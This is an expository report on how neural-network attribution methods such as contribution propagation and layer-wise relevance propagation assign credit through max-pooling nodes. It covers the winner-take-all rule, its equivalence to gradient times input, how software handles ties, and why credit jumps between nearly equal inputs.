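# Assigning credit through max operations when explaining neural networks

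## What a max operation does and what it means to credit its inputs

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number for its role in producing that output. If a network classifies a photograph as a boat, each pixel gets a number, and high numbers mark the pixels the classification depends on. Researchers call these numbers attributions, contributions or relevances, and this report calls them all credit. Many methods compute credit by working backward from the output and dividing it among the parts of the network that produced it. This is easy where the network adds numbers, but much harder at a max operation, which returns the largest of several numbers and discards the rest.

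A neural network consists of computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A typical neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Some units compute something other than a weighted sum, such as a maximum. The word "node" means a unit of any kind.

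The forward pass is the ordinary calculation from input to output. A backward pass starts at the output and carries numbers through the same connections in reverse. Training uses backward passes to compute gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is a slope, the change in the output per unit of change in that input, for very small changes. Explanation methods also use backward passes to carry credit, partly because they are fast. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a forward and a backward pass together give the credit of every input at once, whereas removing inputs one after another and rerunning the network can take hours for one image. Researchers usually display the credits as a heatmap, a picture in the shape of the input, often with red for inputs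 that raised the output and blue for inputs that lowered it.

### Why a sum divides and a max does not

Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, give a small example of a weighted sum. Both weights are 2 and the inputs are 3 and −1, so the output is 2·3 + 2·(−1) = 4. The first input contributed 6 and the second −2. If the inputs trade places, the output is still 4, but now the second input contributed the 6. These figures need no further theory, because they are the terms of the sum, and each term depends on one input only. The same holds for any additive function, that is, any function of the form

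$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n) + b,$$

where the credit of input *i* is simply $f_i(x_i)$ and only the constant *b* belongs to nobody.

Suppose a max node has three inputs, with values 5, 4 and 0. These inputs form the node's pool. The largest, 5, is the winner, and the 4 is the runner-up. The output is 5, with no term for the 4 or the 0.

Perhaps some cleverly chosen separate functions of the three inputs would still add up to the maximum. A short calculation rules this out. For any additive function *F*,

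$$F(5,4,0) + F(0,0,0) = F(5,0,0) + F(0,4,0),$$

because both sides contain exactly the same terms in a different order. For the max, the left side is 5 + 0 = 5 and the right side is 5 + 4 = 9. So the max is a non-additive node: the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. A 4 among zeros makes the output 4, while a 4 beside a 5 leaves no trace in the output.

Landecker and colleagues encountered this problem in networks whose last step was additive. They could easily divide the final score among the high-level features, but each feature was a non-additive function of the pixels, partly because of max nodes in between.

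### Where max operations occur

The max operation in image networks is usually max-pooling, in which a node takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood of an activation map. The pools can be large. In the network of Landecker and colleagues, a node in the first pooling layer takes the maximum over a 5 × 5 neighbourhood at two phases of a filter, so it has 50 inputs. A node in the last pooling layer takes the maximum over every location and scale at which the network applied a given pattern detector.

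Text networks take the maximum over time, meaning over positions in the sentence. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) slides a filter (a fixed set of weights) along the sentence, computes one value for each window of a few consecutive words and keeps only the largest. A sentence of 20 words has 18 windows of three words, so 17 of the 18 values are discarded. Kim used 100 filters for each of three window widths, so every sentence becomes 300 numbers, whatever its length. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes that max-pooling cannot distinguish a feature that occurs once from one that occurs several times. For example, a review that calls a film dull five times may produce the same number as a review that does so once.

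The maximum also suits inputs that have no order. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) classifies objects from sets of points in three-dimensional space. The network turns each point into a list of *K* numbers and then takes, for each place in the list, the maximum over all the points, so the order of the points doesn't affect the output. Qi and colleagues also prove that a subset of at most *K* points, which they call the critical point set, determines the output, so deleting all the other points would not change it.

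Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, put the max inside the neuron. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of the same inputs, each with its own weights, and outputs the largest:

$$h = \max(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_k).$$

If one of the unit's two sums is always 0, the unit computes max(0, *z*), where *z* is the other weighted sum. This max node, with a pool of two, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common activation functions. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that when 0 is the larger value, no gradient flows back through the unit, because changing the weights cannot change a constant. In their experiments, ReLUs output 0 less than 5% of the time under ordinary training, but 60% of the time by the end of training with dropout, which switches off units at random.

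The relation runs the other way too. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, build the maximum of two non-negative numbers out of ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1+x_2).$$

For 5 and 4, this gives ½ + 0 + 4½ = 5. So a network with no pooling layer can still compute a max.

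### Three questions about one pool

Someone who asks how much the 4 mattered in the pool of 5, 4 and 0 may have any of three things in mind.

- **Response:** how does the output change if the 4 becomes very slightly larger or smaller? The gradient measures this.
- **Removal:** how far does the output fall if a neutral value, such as 0, takes the place of the 4? This fall is the removal effect.
- **Division:** if the 5 is a total to share out among the three inputs, how much of it belongs to the 4?

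You can determine response and removal by running the node again with a changed input, once you have chosen the neutral value. No experiment on the node can determine how to divide credit among the inputs, so division requires choosing and defending a rule, such as winner-take-all, which gives all the credit to the largest input.

The questions have different answers even for a weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model in which a saver's capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. A saver deciding where to put the next dollar needs the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and should choose the second investment. But if the saver has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first and only 10,000 from the second, so the first investment contributed more. Montavon and colleagues make the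 same distinction for a network that detects cars. They say the gradient helps answer "what makes this image more/less a car?", not what makes it a car in the first place.

In the savings model, removal and division agree, because removing the second investment lowers the output by exactly its 10,000. Response and removal can disagree completely when a function is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example with a single input, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is 0, which would suggest that the input does not matter, even though the whole rise is due to it.

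Attribution methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. Ancona and colleagues compared five of them and asked when the credits of a group of inputs add up to the drop in output from removing that group. This holds for every group only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were, because one number per input can't record how inputs interact. For example, the pool of 5, 4 and 0 has seven groups that one could remove, but only three credits to describe the effects of removing them.

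They also show the disagreement on an image of a handwritten zero. They ranked its pixels by two methods and deleted them in order of rank. One ranking used the effect of removing each pixel alone, and the other used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one. The output fell faster at first under the first ranking, but after about 20 deletions, the pixels removed under the second had together lowered it more. This is only one image, but it makes plausible their reading that single removals describe each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures what many pixels do together.

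Confusing the division question with the response question can lead to mistakes in practice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods whose credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over some set of comparison inputs, and which treat additive models term by term. They prove that for reasonably rich classes of model, including ordinary neural networks, such credits can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output behaves near the given input. A positive credit does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a credit of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the input. They cite researchers who made the second inference in a study of clinical trials, taking Shapley values (credits that average an input's effect over many combinations of the others) close to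 zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not show that the inference fails for every network. It does show that answering the division question does not, in general, answer the response question. Bilodeau and colleagues prefer to answer the response question by running the model many times.

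### Conservation

Most people who try to answer the division question begin with one requirement, that no credit should appear or disappear on the way. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, made it the foundation of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Write $R_k$ for the credit that node *k* has received and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ for the part of it that goes to input *j*. Conservation is then the condition

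$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k.$$

A node that feeds several others receives part of each one's credit, and its own credit is the sum of these parts. If the condition holds at every node, the credits in each layer, including the pixels, add up to the network's output *f*(*x*). Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current into each junction equals the current out of it, so the current into the whole circuit equals the current out.

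Related requirements on the whole network are called completeness, summation to delta and efficiency. They usually require the credits to add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input. This difference equals the actual output when the reference gives an output of zero, as the reference 0, 0 and 0 does for the pool. Some methods are not designed to produce either total. For example, squared gradients are sometimes used as credits, and they add up to the squared length of the gradient, which generally differs from the output.

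If the max node in the pool has received a credit of 5, conservation requires that $R_1 + R_2 + R_3 = 5$. Credits of 3, 2 and 0 meet this condition, as do 1, 1 and 3, or 9, −4 and 0. Bach and colleagues state that conservation neither determines a unique division nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their example is a rule that divides the score of an additive model in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to the weighted sum with terms 6 and −2, this rule divides the output of 4 into credits of 3 and 1. These credits satisfy conservation, but the second input receives positive credit even though it lowered the output by 2.

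They suggest that further conditions could narrow the choice, such as requiring that an input which sends a larger positive amount into a node receive at least as much of the node's positive credit as one which sends less. For the pool, this would rule out 1, 1 and 3, if it means that the 0 may not receive more than the 5. It would still allow 3, 2 and 0 as well as 4, 1 and 0, and every division in between.

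## Giving all the credit to the largest input

Conservation and the ordering condition leave many ways to divide the output of 5 among the inputs. The most common choice gives all the credit to the input 5 and none to the 4 or the 0, which is the most the largest input can receive without negative credits elsewhere. Landecker and colleagues stated this rule in 2013 as part of their contribution propagation method, and the rule has changed little since.

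### Contribution propagation

In the vocabulary of Landecker and colleagues, the inputs of a node are its children, and the nodes that receive its output are its parents. Their central idea is that a node mattered to the classification if it mattered to its parents and its parents mattered to the classification. As a formula,

$$C(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{parents}(i)} C(i \mid j)\; C(j).$$

Here $C(j)$ is the contribution of parent *j* to the final score, and $C(i \mid j)$, the partial contribution, is the fraction of *j*'s value that is due to child *i*. Suppose a node accounts for 0.6 of one parent's value and 0.5 of another's, and the parents' contributions are 5 and −2. The node's own contribution is then 0.6 · 5 + 0.5 · (−2) = 2.

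The calculation starts at the classifier, a weighted sum in which each high-level feature contributes one term. The formula then gives the contributions in each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels. The method only explains a classification the network has already made, so it doesn't change the network.

What remains is to define the partial contributions, and Landecker and colleagues impose two requirements on them:

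$$\sum_i C(i \mid j) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 \le C(i \mid j) \le 1.$$

The fractions must sum to 1, which is the conservation requirement. Landecker and colleagues trained their classifier without a constant term, so the contributions in every layer add up to the whole score.

The requirement that no fraction be negative is more restrictive. An ordinary weighted sum with terms 6 and −2 violates it, because the terms are 1.5 and −0.5 of the total, 4. Their network meets the requirement by having no weighted sums below the classifier, only layers of pattern matching that alternate with layers of max nodes. Only the classifier can therefore make credit negative. If a feature counted against a class, all the credit that pixels receive from it is negative.

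A pattern-matching node compares its inputs $x_i$ with a stored pattern $P_i$. Its value is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the inputs move away from the pattern:

$$\exp\Big(-\beta \sum_i (x_i - P_i)^2\Big) = \prod_i \exp\big(-\beta (x_i - P_i)^2\big).$$

The constant β sets how fast the value falls. The right-hand side is a product with one factor per input, and the rule gives each input a share of the credit in proportion to its factor. With factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the node's value is 0.27 and the shares are 75% and 25%. Because the rule doesn't allow negative shares, the second input gets a quarter of the credit even though its poor match pulled the value down from 0.9 to 0.27.

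For a max node the rule is

$$C(i \mid j) = \begin{cases} 1/r & \text{if } x_i \text{ equals the maximum} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *r* is the number of inputs that share the maximum. Usually *r* is 1 and the winner takes everything. The justification is short. An input mattered to the max if it was itself the maximum, so "we view the max function as a type of switch". The comparison is to a railway switch or an electrical one, which connects a single line to the output. (Later work on deconvolution uses "switch" for the recorded position of the winner.)

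The rule has a large effect on the heatmap. Each high-level feature in this network is a maximum over all locations and scales, so unless there is a tie, all its credit goes to one location. The node there has 392 inputs, covering a 7 × 7 neighbourhood in eight orientations. Each input is also a max node and sends its share to one of its own 50 inputs, each of which covers 11 × 11 pixels. Based on the spacing of the nodes, all these pixels lie in a square about 43 pixels wide, which is less than 3% of a 256 × 256 image. A slightly weaker match to the same pattern elsewhere in the image gets no credit from this feature.

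### Two experiments on images

Landecker and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known answer. They trained the network to distinguish an L shape from an inverted L, using ten images of each, with small random rotations, random positions and background noise. The network stored only two patterns, one from around the corner of each shape. Every test image showed nine different shapes in a 3 × 3 grid, including one L and one inverted L. Because both classes were present, the scores fell close to the boundary between them. The heatmaps were red (for L) around the L and blue (for inverted L) around the inverted L. Landecker and colleagues took this as evidence that the algorithm is correct.

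The result does show that the two winners lay on the right shapes. But with two stored patterns, only two max nodes feed the classifier, so winner-take-all can colour at most two patches of the image, barring ties. Most of the other seven shapes would have stayed blank wherever the winners were. A rule that gives some credit to runners-up might have coloured shapes that partly resemble an L, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it should.

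The second experiment used photographs of chairs and dalmatians from Caltech101, a standard collection for object recognition. Each category had 60 images, split at random ten times into 30 for training and 30 for testing. The network stored 1,000 patterns taken at random from the training images and classified 94% of the test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

Many heatmaps put the credit on the object, but others put it mainly on the background. In one, the area around a chair was dark red, the colour for strong evidence of a chair, and Landecker and colleagues could not explain why the network treated the background that way. They went through the 60 test images by eye and judged that 5 were correct classifications of this surprising kind, but acknowledged that they had no measure for it. They also pasted a dalmatian and a chair into one picture. The network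 classified it as a dalmatian, and the heatmap showed weak evidence for a chair on the chair's side and stronger evidence for a dalmatian on the dog.

They conclude that high accuracy on Caltech101 may partly reflect background cues, and the heatmaps give some reason to suspect this. But the count of 5 depends on the max rule. Suppose a stored pattern matches a chair leg with a value of 0.80 and a patch of wallpaper with 0.81. Winner-take-all then gives all the feature's credit to the wallpaper, even though the leg alone would have produced almost the same score. Blanking out the backgrounds and classifying the images again would have separated such cases from images where the network needed the background. Neither experiment includes this test or compares winner-take-all with another rule for max nodes, so they cannot show that it divides credit better than an alternative would.

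### How LRP arrived at the same rule

Bach and colleagues reached winner-take-all by a different route, as the limit of a rule for averages. They were explaining bag-of-words image classifiers, which predate today's deep networks. Such a classifier describes many small regions of an image, scores each region against a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns, and pools the scores for each pattern into one number. Some of these classifiers pool by averaging and others by taking the maximum. The generalized mean covers both:

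$$M_p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The generalized mean with exponent *p* is the ordinary average when *p* = 1 and approaches the maximum as *p* grows. Bach and colleagues give each input credit in proportion to $x_i^{\,p}$, its term in the sum. They warn that the simpler rule for sums, which ignores *p*, may be inappropriate when the classifier pools by maximum.

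In the pool of 5, 4 and 0, the winner's share is

$$\frac{5^p}{5^p + 4^p + 0^p} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.8^{\,p}}.$$

| *p* | Share of the 5 | Share of the 4 | Share of the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| limit (maximum) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If *r* inputs share the maximum, their powers are equal for every *p*, so each receives 1/*r* in the limit. Contribution propagation uses the same rule. Bach and colleagues note that max-pooling fits into LRP in the same way. They drop the ban on negative fractions because LRP has to handle ordinary weighted sums, but this makes no difference at a max node.

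Winner-take-all soon became a convention. In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021) used LRP to inspect a network that reads digits from two sources. They call winner-take-all "commonly used" at max-pooling layers and cite Bach and colleagues for it.

### Text networks

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply LRP to text. Their network resembles Kim's sentence classifier, but it sorts messages from online discussion groups into 20 topics. It has 800 filters that each look at two consecutive words, and for each filter it keeps the maximum over the whole message. They cut the messages off at 400 words, so a filter produces up to 399 values, and the backward pass gives all of the filter's credit to one of them. In a second paper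 from the same year, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, wrote the rule out as a formula. If filter *j* has received the credit $R_j$ and its largest value lies at position $t^*$, then

$$R_{j,t^*} = R_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{j,t} = 0 \quad \text{at every other position } t.$$

The winning position then divides its credit among the words in its window. A word's total is the sum of the credit it receives from all the filters, and a word that appears in no winning window gets exactly 0.

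In the first paper, Arras and colleagues tested LRP by deleting words from the 4,963 test messages of at least 100 words, replacing the deleted words' vectors with zeros. For messages the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest credit first. Accuracy fell fastest under LRP's ranking, more slowly under a ranking by squared gradients, and slowest under random deletion. For messages the network had classified wrongly, they deleted the words with the lowest credit first. Under LRP's ranking this raised accuracy, because LRP gives negative credit to words that count against the correct topic. Squared gradients are never negative, so they can't identify such words.

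This is good evidence for LRP over squared gradients on this network, but it is not evidence for or against the max rule. The gradient also passes through a max layer only via the largest input, so both rankings ignore the other inputs in the same way. LRP's advantage must therefore come from how it treats the rest of the network.

### Why the rule equals gradient times input

The second paper calls winner-take-all analogous to the rule for passing gradients back during training. At a max node with a unique winner, winner-take-all gives exactly the same credits as gradient times input, an attribution method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input.

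Let $x_w$ be the unique winner. Because it is strictly larger than the other inputs, it stays the largest when any input changes by a sufficiently small amount. Close to the given inputs, therefore, the node computes the function $\max(x) = x_w$ and nothing else. Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \max}{\partial x_w} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \max}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq w.$$

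Multiplying each slope by its input and adding the products gives

$$\sum_i x_i \,\frac{\partial \max}{\partial x_i} = x_w = \max(x).$$

For the pool of 5, 4 and 0, the products are 5 · 1, 4 · 0 and 0 · 0, so the credits are 5, 0 and 0, which add up to the output. If the node received a different amount *R* from above, one divides each product by the output to get the fractions 1, 0 and 0, then multiplies them by *R*. When the maximum is 0, this division is impossible, but one can still apply winner-take-all directly.

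The shares that Bach and colleagues use for generalized means obey the same equation. For positive inputs, the derivative of $M_p$ leads to

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial x_i} = M_p \cdot \frac{x_i^{\,p}}{\sum_k x_k^{\,p}},$$

which is the value of the mean multiplied by the share of input *i*. So gradient times input already gives the 56% and 44% of the ordinary average, and the two derivations of winner-take-all are really one.

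The equation also holds when a network builds its maximum out of other parts. Montavon and colleagues make a max from three ReLUs, two of which are active when the inputs are 5 and 4. One computes ½(5 − 4) and gives the inputs credits of 2.5 and −2. The other computes ½(5 + 4) and gives them 2.5 and 2. The totals are 5 and 0, as at a real max node. The totals match because gradient times input divides each weighted sum into its terms. LRP rules that divide weighted sums in other ways can give other totals.

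### The case for the rule

Winner-take-all is exact in a stronger sense than conservation requires. In the region where the first input is the largest, the max is an additive function, $f(x) = x_1$, although no additive function equals the max everywhere, as the calculation with 5, 4 and 0 showed. Apart from constants, $f$ is the only additive function that agrees with the max in that region. Anyone who accepts the terms of a weighted sum as credits has reason to accept 5, 0 and 0 here, because they are the terms of the function the node computes. But the region may be small. In this pool, the max no longer equals $x_1$ once the 4 rises by more than 1.

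The rule also follows the value's path through the network. The node outputs its largest input unchanged, and the other inputs don't reach later layers. Lowering the 4 to 0 or −100 therefore changes no later calculation. PointNet's critical points are a larger example, since deleting every point outside the critical set leaves the output the same. This supports giving the other inputs no credit, but it supports giving the largest input all the credit only if no other input would have replaced it. In this example, the output without the 5 would be 4.

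In practice, ease of use probably matters as much as these arguments. The backward pass needs only the position of the largest input in each pool, which the gradient calculation needs anyway. It doesn't need a reference input, extra runs of the network or a parameter such as *p*, whereas sharing rules and removal tests need at least one of these.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods that otherwise differ widely still treat max nodes this way. In *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) use a ball or roller bearing's vibrations to predict how long it will last. Their network turns the vibration signal into images and frequency measurements, processes the two in separate branches and combines the results. They use LRP to trace the prediction back to both kinds of input. At max-pooling layers, they divide the credit equally among the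 positions that share the maximum and give the rest 0, which is the 1/*r* rule of 2013.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites a trained network as a positive and a negative stream, both with only non-negative weights, and runs LRP through both. The weighted sums behave quite differently from those in the original network, but the max-pooling layers still assign all credit "to the location that achieved the maximum activation".

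The rule also appears in theoretical work. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move from the output towards the input, and their routes determine the credits. Players at a max-pooling node always move to the input with the highest payoff. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) states that in LRP, a max node passes all of its relevance to the winner and none to the other inputs, whichever rule is chosen for the other layers. If the whole network is a single max of two unequal inputs, every such rule therefore gives the larger input the entire output.

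## Ties, near-ties and sudden jumps in credit

Winner-take-all gives all the credit to the largest input, however small its lead. In a max pool with inputs 5 and 4.99, the output is 5 and the credits are 5 and 0. If the two values swap, each input changes by only 0.01 and the output stays at 5, but the credits become 0 and 5.

On a heatmap, the credit moves to another part of the image, sometimes far away. Landecker and colleagues used max nodes that cover every location in the image, so a change in brightness too small to see could in principle move a feature's credit from one side to the other.

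The jump comes from the gradient. The slopes for the two inputs are 1 and 0 while the first input is larger, and they switch directly to 0 and 1 when the second becomes larger. Winner-take-all gives the same credits as gradient times input, so its credits jump at the same point.

### The gradient at an exact tie

Suppose both inputs to the max are 5. If the first rises by 0.01, the output also rises by 0.01, so the slope is 1. If the first falls by 0.01, the output stays at 5 because the second input is still 5, so the slope is 0. Because the two slopes differ, the max has no gradient at this point.

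Mathematicians replace the missing gradient with a set of candidates, the subdifferential. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, describe each candidate for the max as a weighted average in which only the winners may have weight:

$$\partial \max(x) = \Big\{(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n) \;:\; \mu_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \mu_i = 1,\quad \mu_i = 0 \text{ if } x_i < \max(x)\Big\}.$$

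When there is a single winner, the set contains only the ordinary gradient. For the pool of 5 and 5, it contains every pair (μ, 1 − μ) with μ between 0 and 1, such as (1, 0), (0.3, 0.7) and (½, ½). All these pairs satisfy conservation, because 5μ + 5(1 − μ) = 5 for any μ, so conservation doesn't determine how to split the credit.

A program needs a convention for choosing one of these pairs. An equal split gives each of *r* tied winners a weight of 1/*r*, as contribution propagation does. The first-index convention gives all the credit to the winner that comes first in the computer's ordering, which in an image is usually the one nearest the top left. A program could also pick one winner at random. This averages out to the equal split over many runs, but any single heatmap shows only one of the winners.

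A mathematical reason to prefer the equal split is that it is the shortest candidate vector, meaning that its squared weights have the smallest sum. This helps when a training step is meant to lower the output of the pool of 5 and 5. A step along (1, 0) lowers only the first input, so the output stays at 5. A step along (½, ½) lowers both inputs and therefore the output. PyTorch, a major neural network library, lists the shortest candidate as its general rule for convex functions, which include the max, because it is the direction of steepest descent.

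### What software does at a tie

The documentation and source code of the main libraries show that the convention for ties depends on the call, mostly on whether it keeps track of where the maximum was. This differs from the 2018 account by McFee and colleagues, who wrote that most implementations pick one winner at random.

Calls that return only the largest value usually split the gradient evenly among tied entries. PyTorch's *torch.amax* does this, as does its ordinary max when applied to a whole array. PyTorch's function for comparing two arrays entry by entry gives each tied entry half the gradient, as users discuss in *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, a thread on PyTorch's forum. A published copy of JAX's source code divides the corresponding function's gradient by the number of tied entries, as does an older copy of TensorFlow's code in Android's source repository.

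Calls that return or store the maximum's position usually give the whole gradient to that position. PyTorch's max does this when it runs along one axis of an array. It finds the position with the same calculation as *torch.argmax*, which returns the first maximum if there are several. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.MaxPoolGradWithArgmax*, which computes gradients for max-pooling, takes the stored index of each output's maximum as an input.

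Two programs that compute the same function can return different gradients when inputs tie. The forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* gives an example with two inputs, both equal to 1. PyTorch's max returns the gradient (0.5, 0.5), while Python's built-in max, applied to the same PyTorch array, returns (1, 0).

In PaddlePaddle, another library, *max* sends the full gradient to every tied winner, while *amax* splits it evenly among them, according to the *amax* documentation. For the pool of 5 and 5, *max* gives the gradient (1, 1), which is not in the subdifferential because its weights add up to 2 instead of 1. Gradient times input would then assign a credit of 5 to each input, a total of 10 for an output of 5, which violates conservation.

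### How often the choice matters

In exact arithmetic, ties should hardly ever occur, since two unrelated real numbers are almost never equal. But computers round every number to a fixed number of bits. In the standard 16-bit format, the numbers just below 5 are 1/256 apart, so 4.999 rounds to 5 and ties with it. In the standard 32-bit format, the spacing is about 0.0000005, so 4.999 and 5 stay distinct.

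Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, measured how much the convention for ties matters in practice. The study compared pairs of networks that differed only in how their max-pooling layers handled ties. One network assigned the gradient to the first tied index, which Boustany describes as the usual implementation in software libraries, and the other split it evenly among the tied indices. Both received the same images and random weights, and Boustany summed the absolute differences between their gradients with respect to the weights.

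On a small network for handwritten digits at 32-bit precision, the two gradients differed in every comparison. In 98.78% of cases the difference was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, which is no more than rounding error. In the other 1.22% it was much larger, typically around 10⁻³. The small differences can occur even where the two conventions agree mathematically. For example, if four inputs of 1.4 all depend on one weight, a program may take one term of 1.4 or add four quarters of it, and the results can round differently.

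Boustany set a threshold for each precision to separate real disagreement from rounding. At 32 and 64 bits, the threshold was the largest difference between repeated runs of the same program on a graphics processor, where the order of additions can vary. At 16 bits, repeated runs showed no difference, so the threshold was the smallest difference that two conventions for the ReLU produced. Boustany then drew 1,000 sets of random weights for VGG11, a common image network, and ran the network with each set on all of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in groups called mini-batches.

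| Precision | Networks with a difference above the threshold | Mini-batches with such a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

At 32 bits, larger mini-batches were affected more often, as expected if any image in the batch can contain a tie. Making the network deeper had little effect. Batch normalization, which rescales activations using the statistics of the mini-batch, made the differences more frequent.

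These percentages show that whether the convention matters at all can depend on numerical precision. They do not measure how many pools had ties, because one tie that affects the weights enough can put a whole mini-batch over the threshold. The networks were also untrained.

The convention made no visible difference to training. Boustany trained networks with a blend of the two conventions,

$$(1-\beta)\cdot \text{first index} + \beta \cdot \text{equal split},$$

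where β = 0 is the first index and β = 1 the equal split. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was much the same for β of 0, 1, 10 and 100, even at 16 bits. Training became unstable only at values in the thousands, which no one would use in practice. Boustany still recommends the equal split, because gradients with smaller norms make training more robust.

This result is less reassuring for explanations than for training. Training combines the gradients of many images over many steps, so an arbitrary choice in one pool has little effect on the final network. A heatmap usually comes from a single backward pass, where the same choice determines which pixels receive credit. Boustany did not measure pixel credits, so the study does not show how much heatmaps would differ.

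It does give a small example of how arbitrary local choices can combine badly. The function 2·ReLU(*x*) − ⅓·ReLU(−*x*) has slope 2 to the right of 0 and slope ⅓ to the left, so any slope between ⅓ and 2 would be permissible at 0. If a program takes the ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0, which is permissible for a single ReLU, the backward pass returns 0 for the whole function, which is outside that range.

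### Ties at zero and ties in flat regions

Max-pooling often follows a ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0. If all four inputs of a 2 × 2 pool were negative before the ReLU, the pool contains four tied zeros. Goodfellow and colleagues found that ReLUs trained with dropout output 0 about 60% of the time. If neighbouring activations were independent, 13% of 2 × 2 pools (0.6⁴) would contain only zeros. Neighbouring activations tend to be similar, so the true share is probably higher.

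Boustany gives an example in which the gradient depends on how a tie at zero is handled. The pool contains *t*, 2*t*, 3*t* and 4*t*, where *t* is a single weight, so all four inputs are 0 when *t* = 0. The first-index convention gives the slope of the first input, 1, while the equal split gives the average of all four slopes, 2.5. Both are permissible because they lie in the range from 1, the output's slope for negative *t*, to 4, its slope for positive *t*.

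For credit, however, most ties at zero are harmless. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by an input of 0, so every tied input gets zero credit under any convention. If the pool directly follows a ReLU, a plain gradient also stops at the ReLU, whichever zero the pool selects. This is because the ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs, and users in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)* conclude that PyTorch also uses 0 at exactly 0.

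Only ties between positive values affect a heatmap. Boustany notes that equal values in a pool are common in flat areas of an image, such as plain surfaces and the black background of handwritten digits. A filter applied to identical patches at four neighbouring positions produces four equal activations. If they are positive, the first-index convention gives all the credit to the top-left position.

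### Explanation continuity

Splitting credit equally at an exact tie changes the credits only at that point, so credit still jumps from one input to the other. If the first input stays at 5 and the second rises from 4.99 to just above 5, the credits go from 5 and 0 to 2.5 and 2.5 at the tie, and then immediately to 0 and slightly more than 5.

Montavon and colleagues call the missing property explanation continuity. If two inputs are nearly equivalent, the explanations of their outputs should be nearly equivalent too, provided that the network's output is itself continuous. They measure how badly a method violates this by looking for the largest value of

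$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x')\rVert_1}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2},$$

where *R*(*x*) is the list of credits for input *x*. The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in credit. The denominator is the ordinary distance between the two inputs.

Under winner-take-all, the inputs (5, 4.99) and (4.99, 5) give a numerator of 5 + 5 = 10 and a denominator of about 0.014, so the ratio is about 707. Replacing 4.99 with 4.9999 raises the ratio to about 70,700. It grows without limit as the two values approach each other.

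Montavon and colleagues illustrate this by comparing squared gradients, gradient times input and deep Taylor LRP on their max built from ReLUs. With the first two methods, credit jumps where the inputs are equal, but with deep Taylor LRP it doesn't. In this network, deep Taylor LRP divides the credit of each weighted sum among its positive terms only, in proportion to their size.

The pool of 5 and 4.99 shows why. The ReLU that computes ½(5 − 4.99) gives 0.005, all of which goes to the first input because it is the only positive term. The ReLU for the reverse difference gives 0. The ReLU that computes ½(5 + 4.99) gives 4.995, of which 2.5 goes to the first input and 2.495 to the second. The total credits are 2.505 and 2.495. Swapping the inputs swaps the credits, but this changes each credit by only 0.01. The ratio is now about 1.4.

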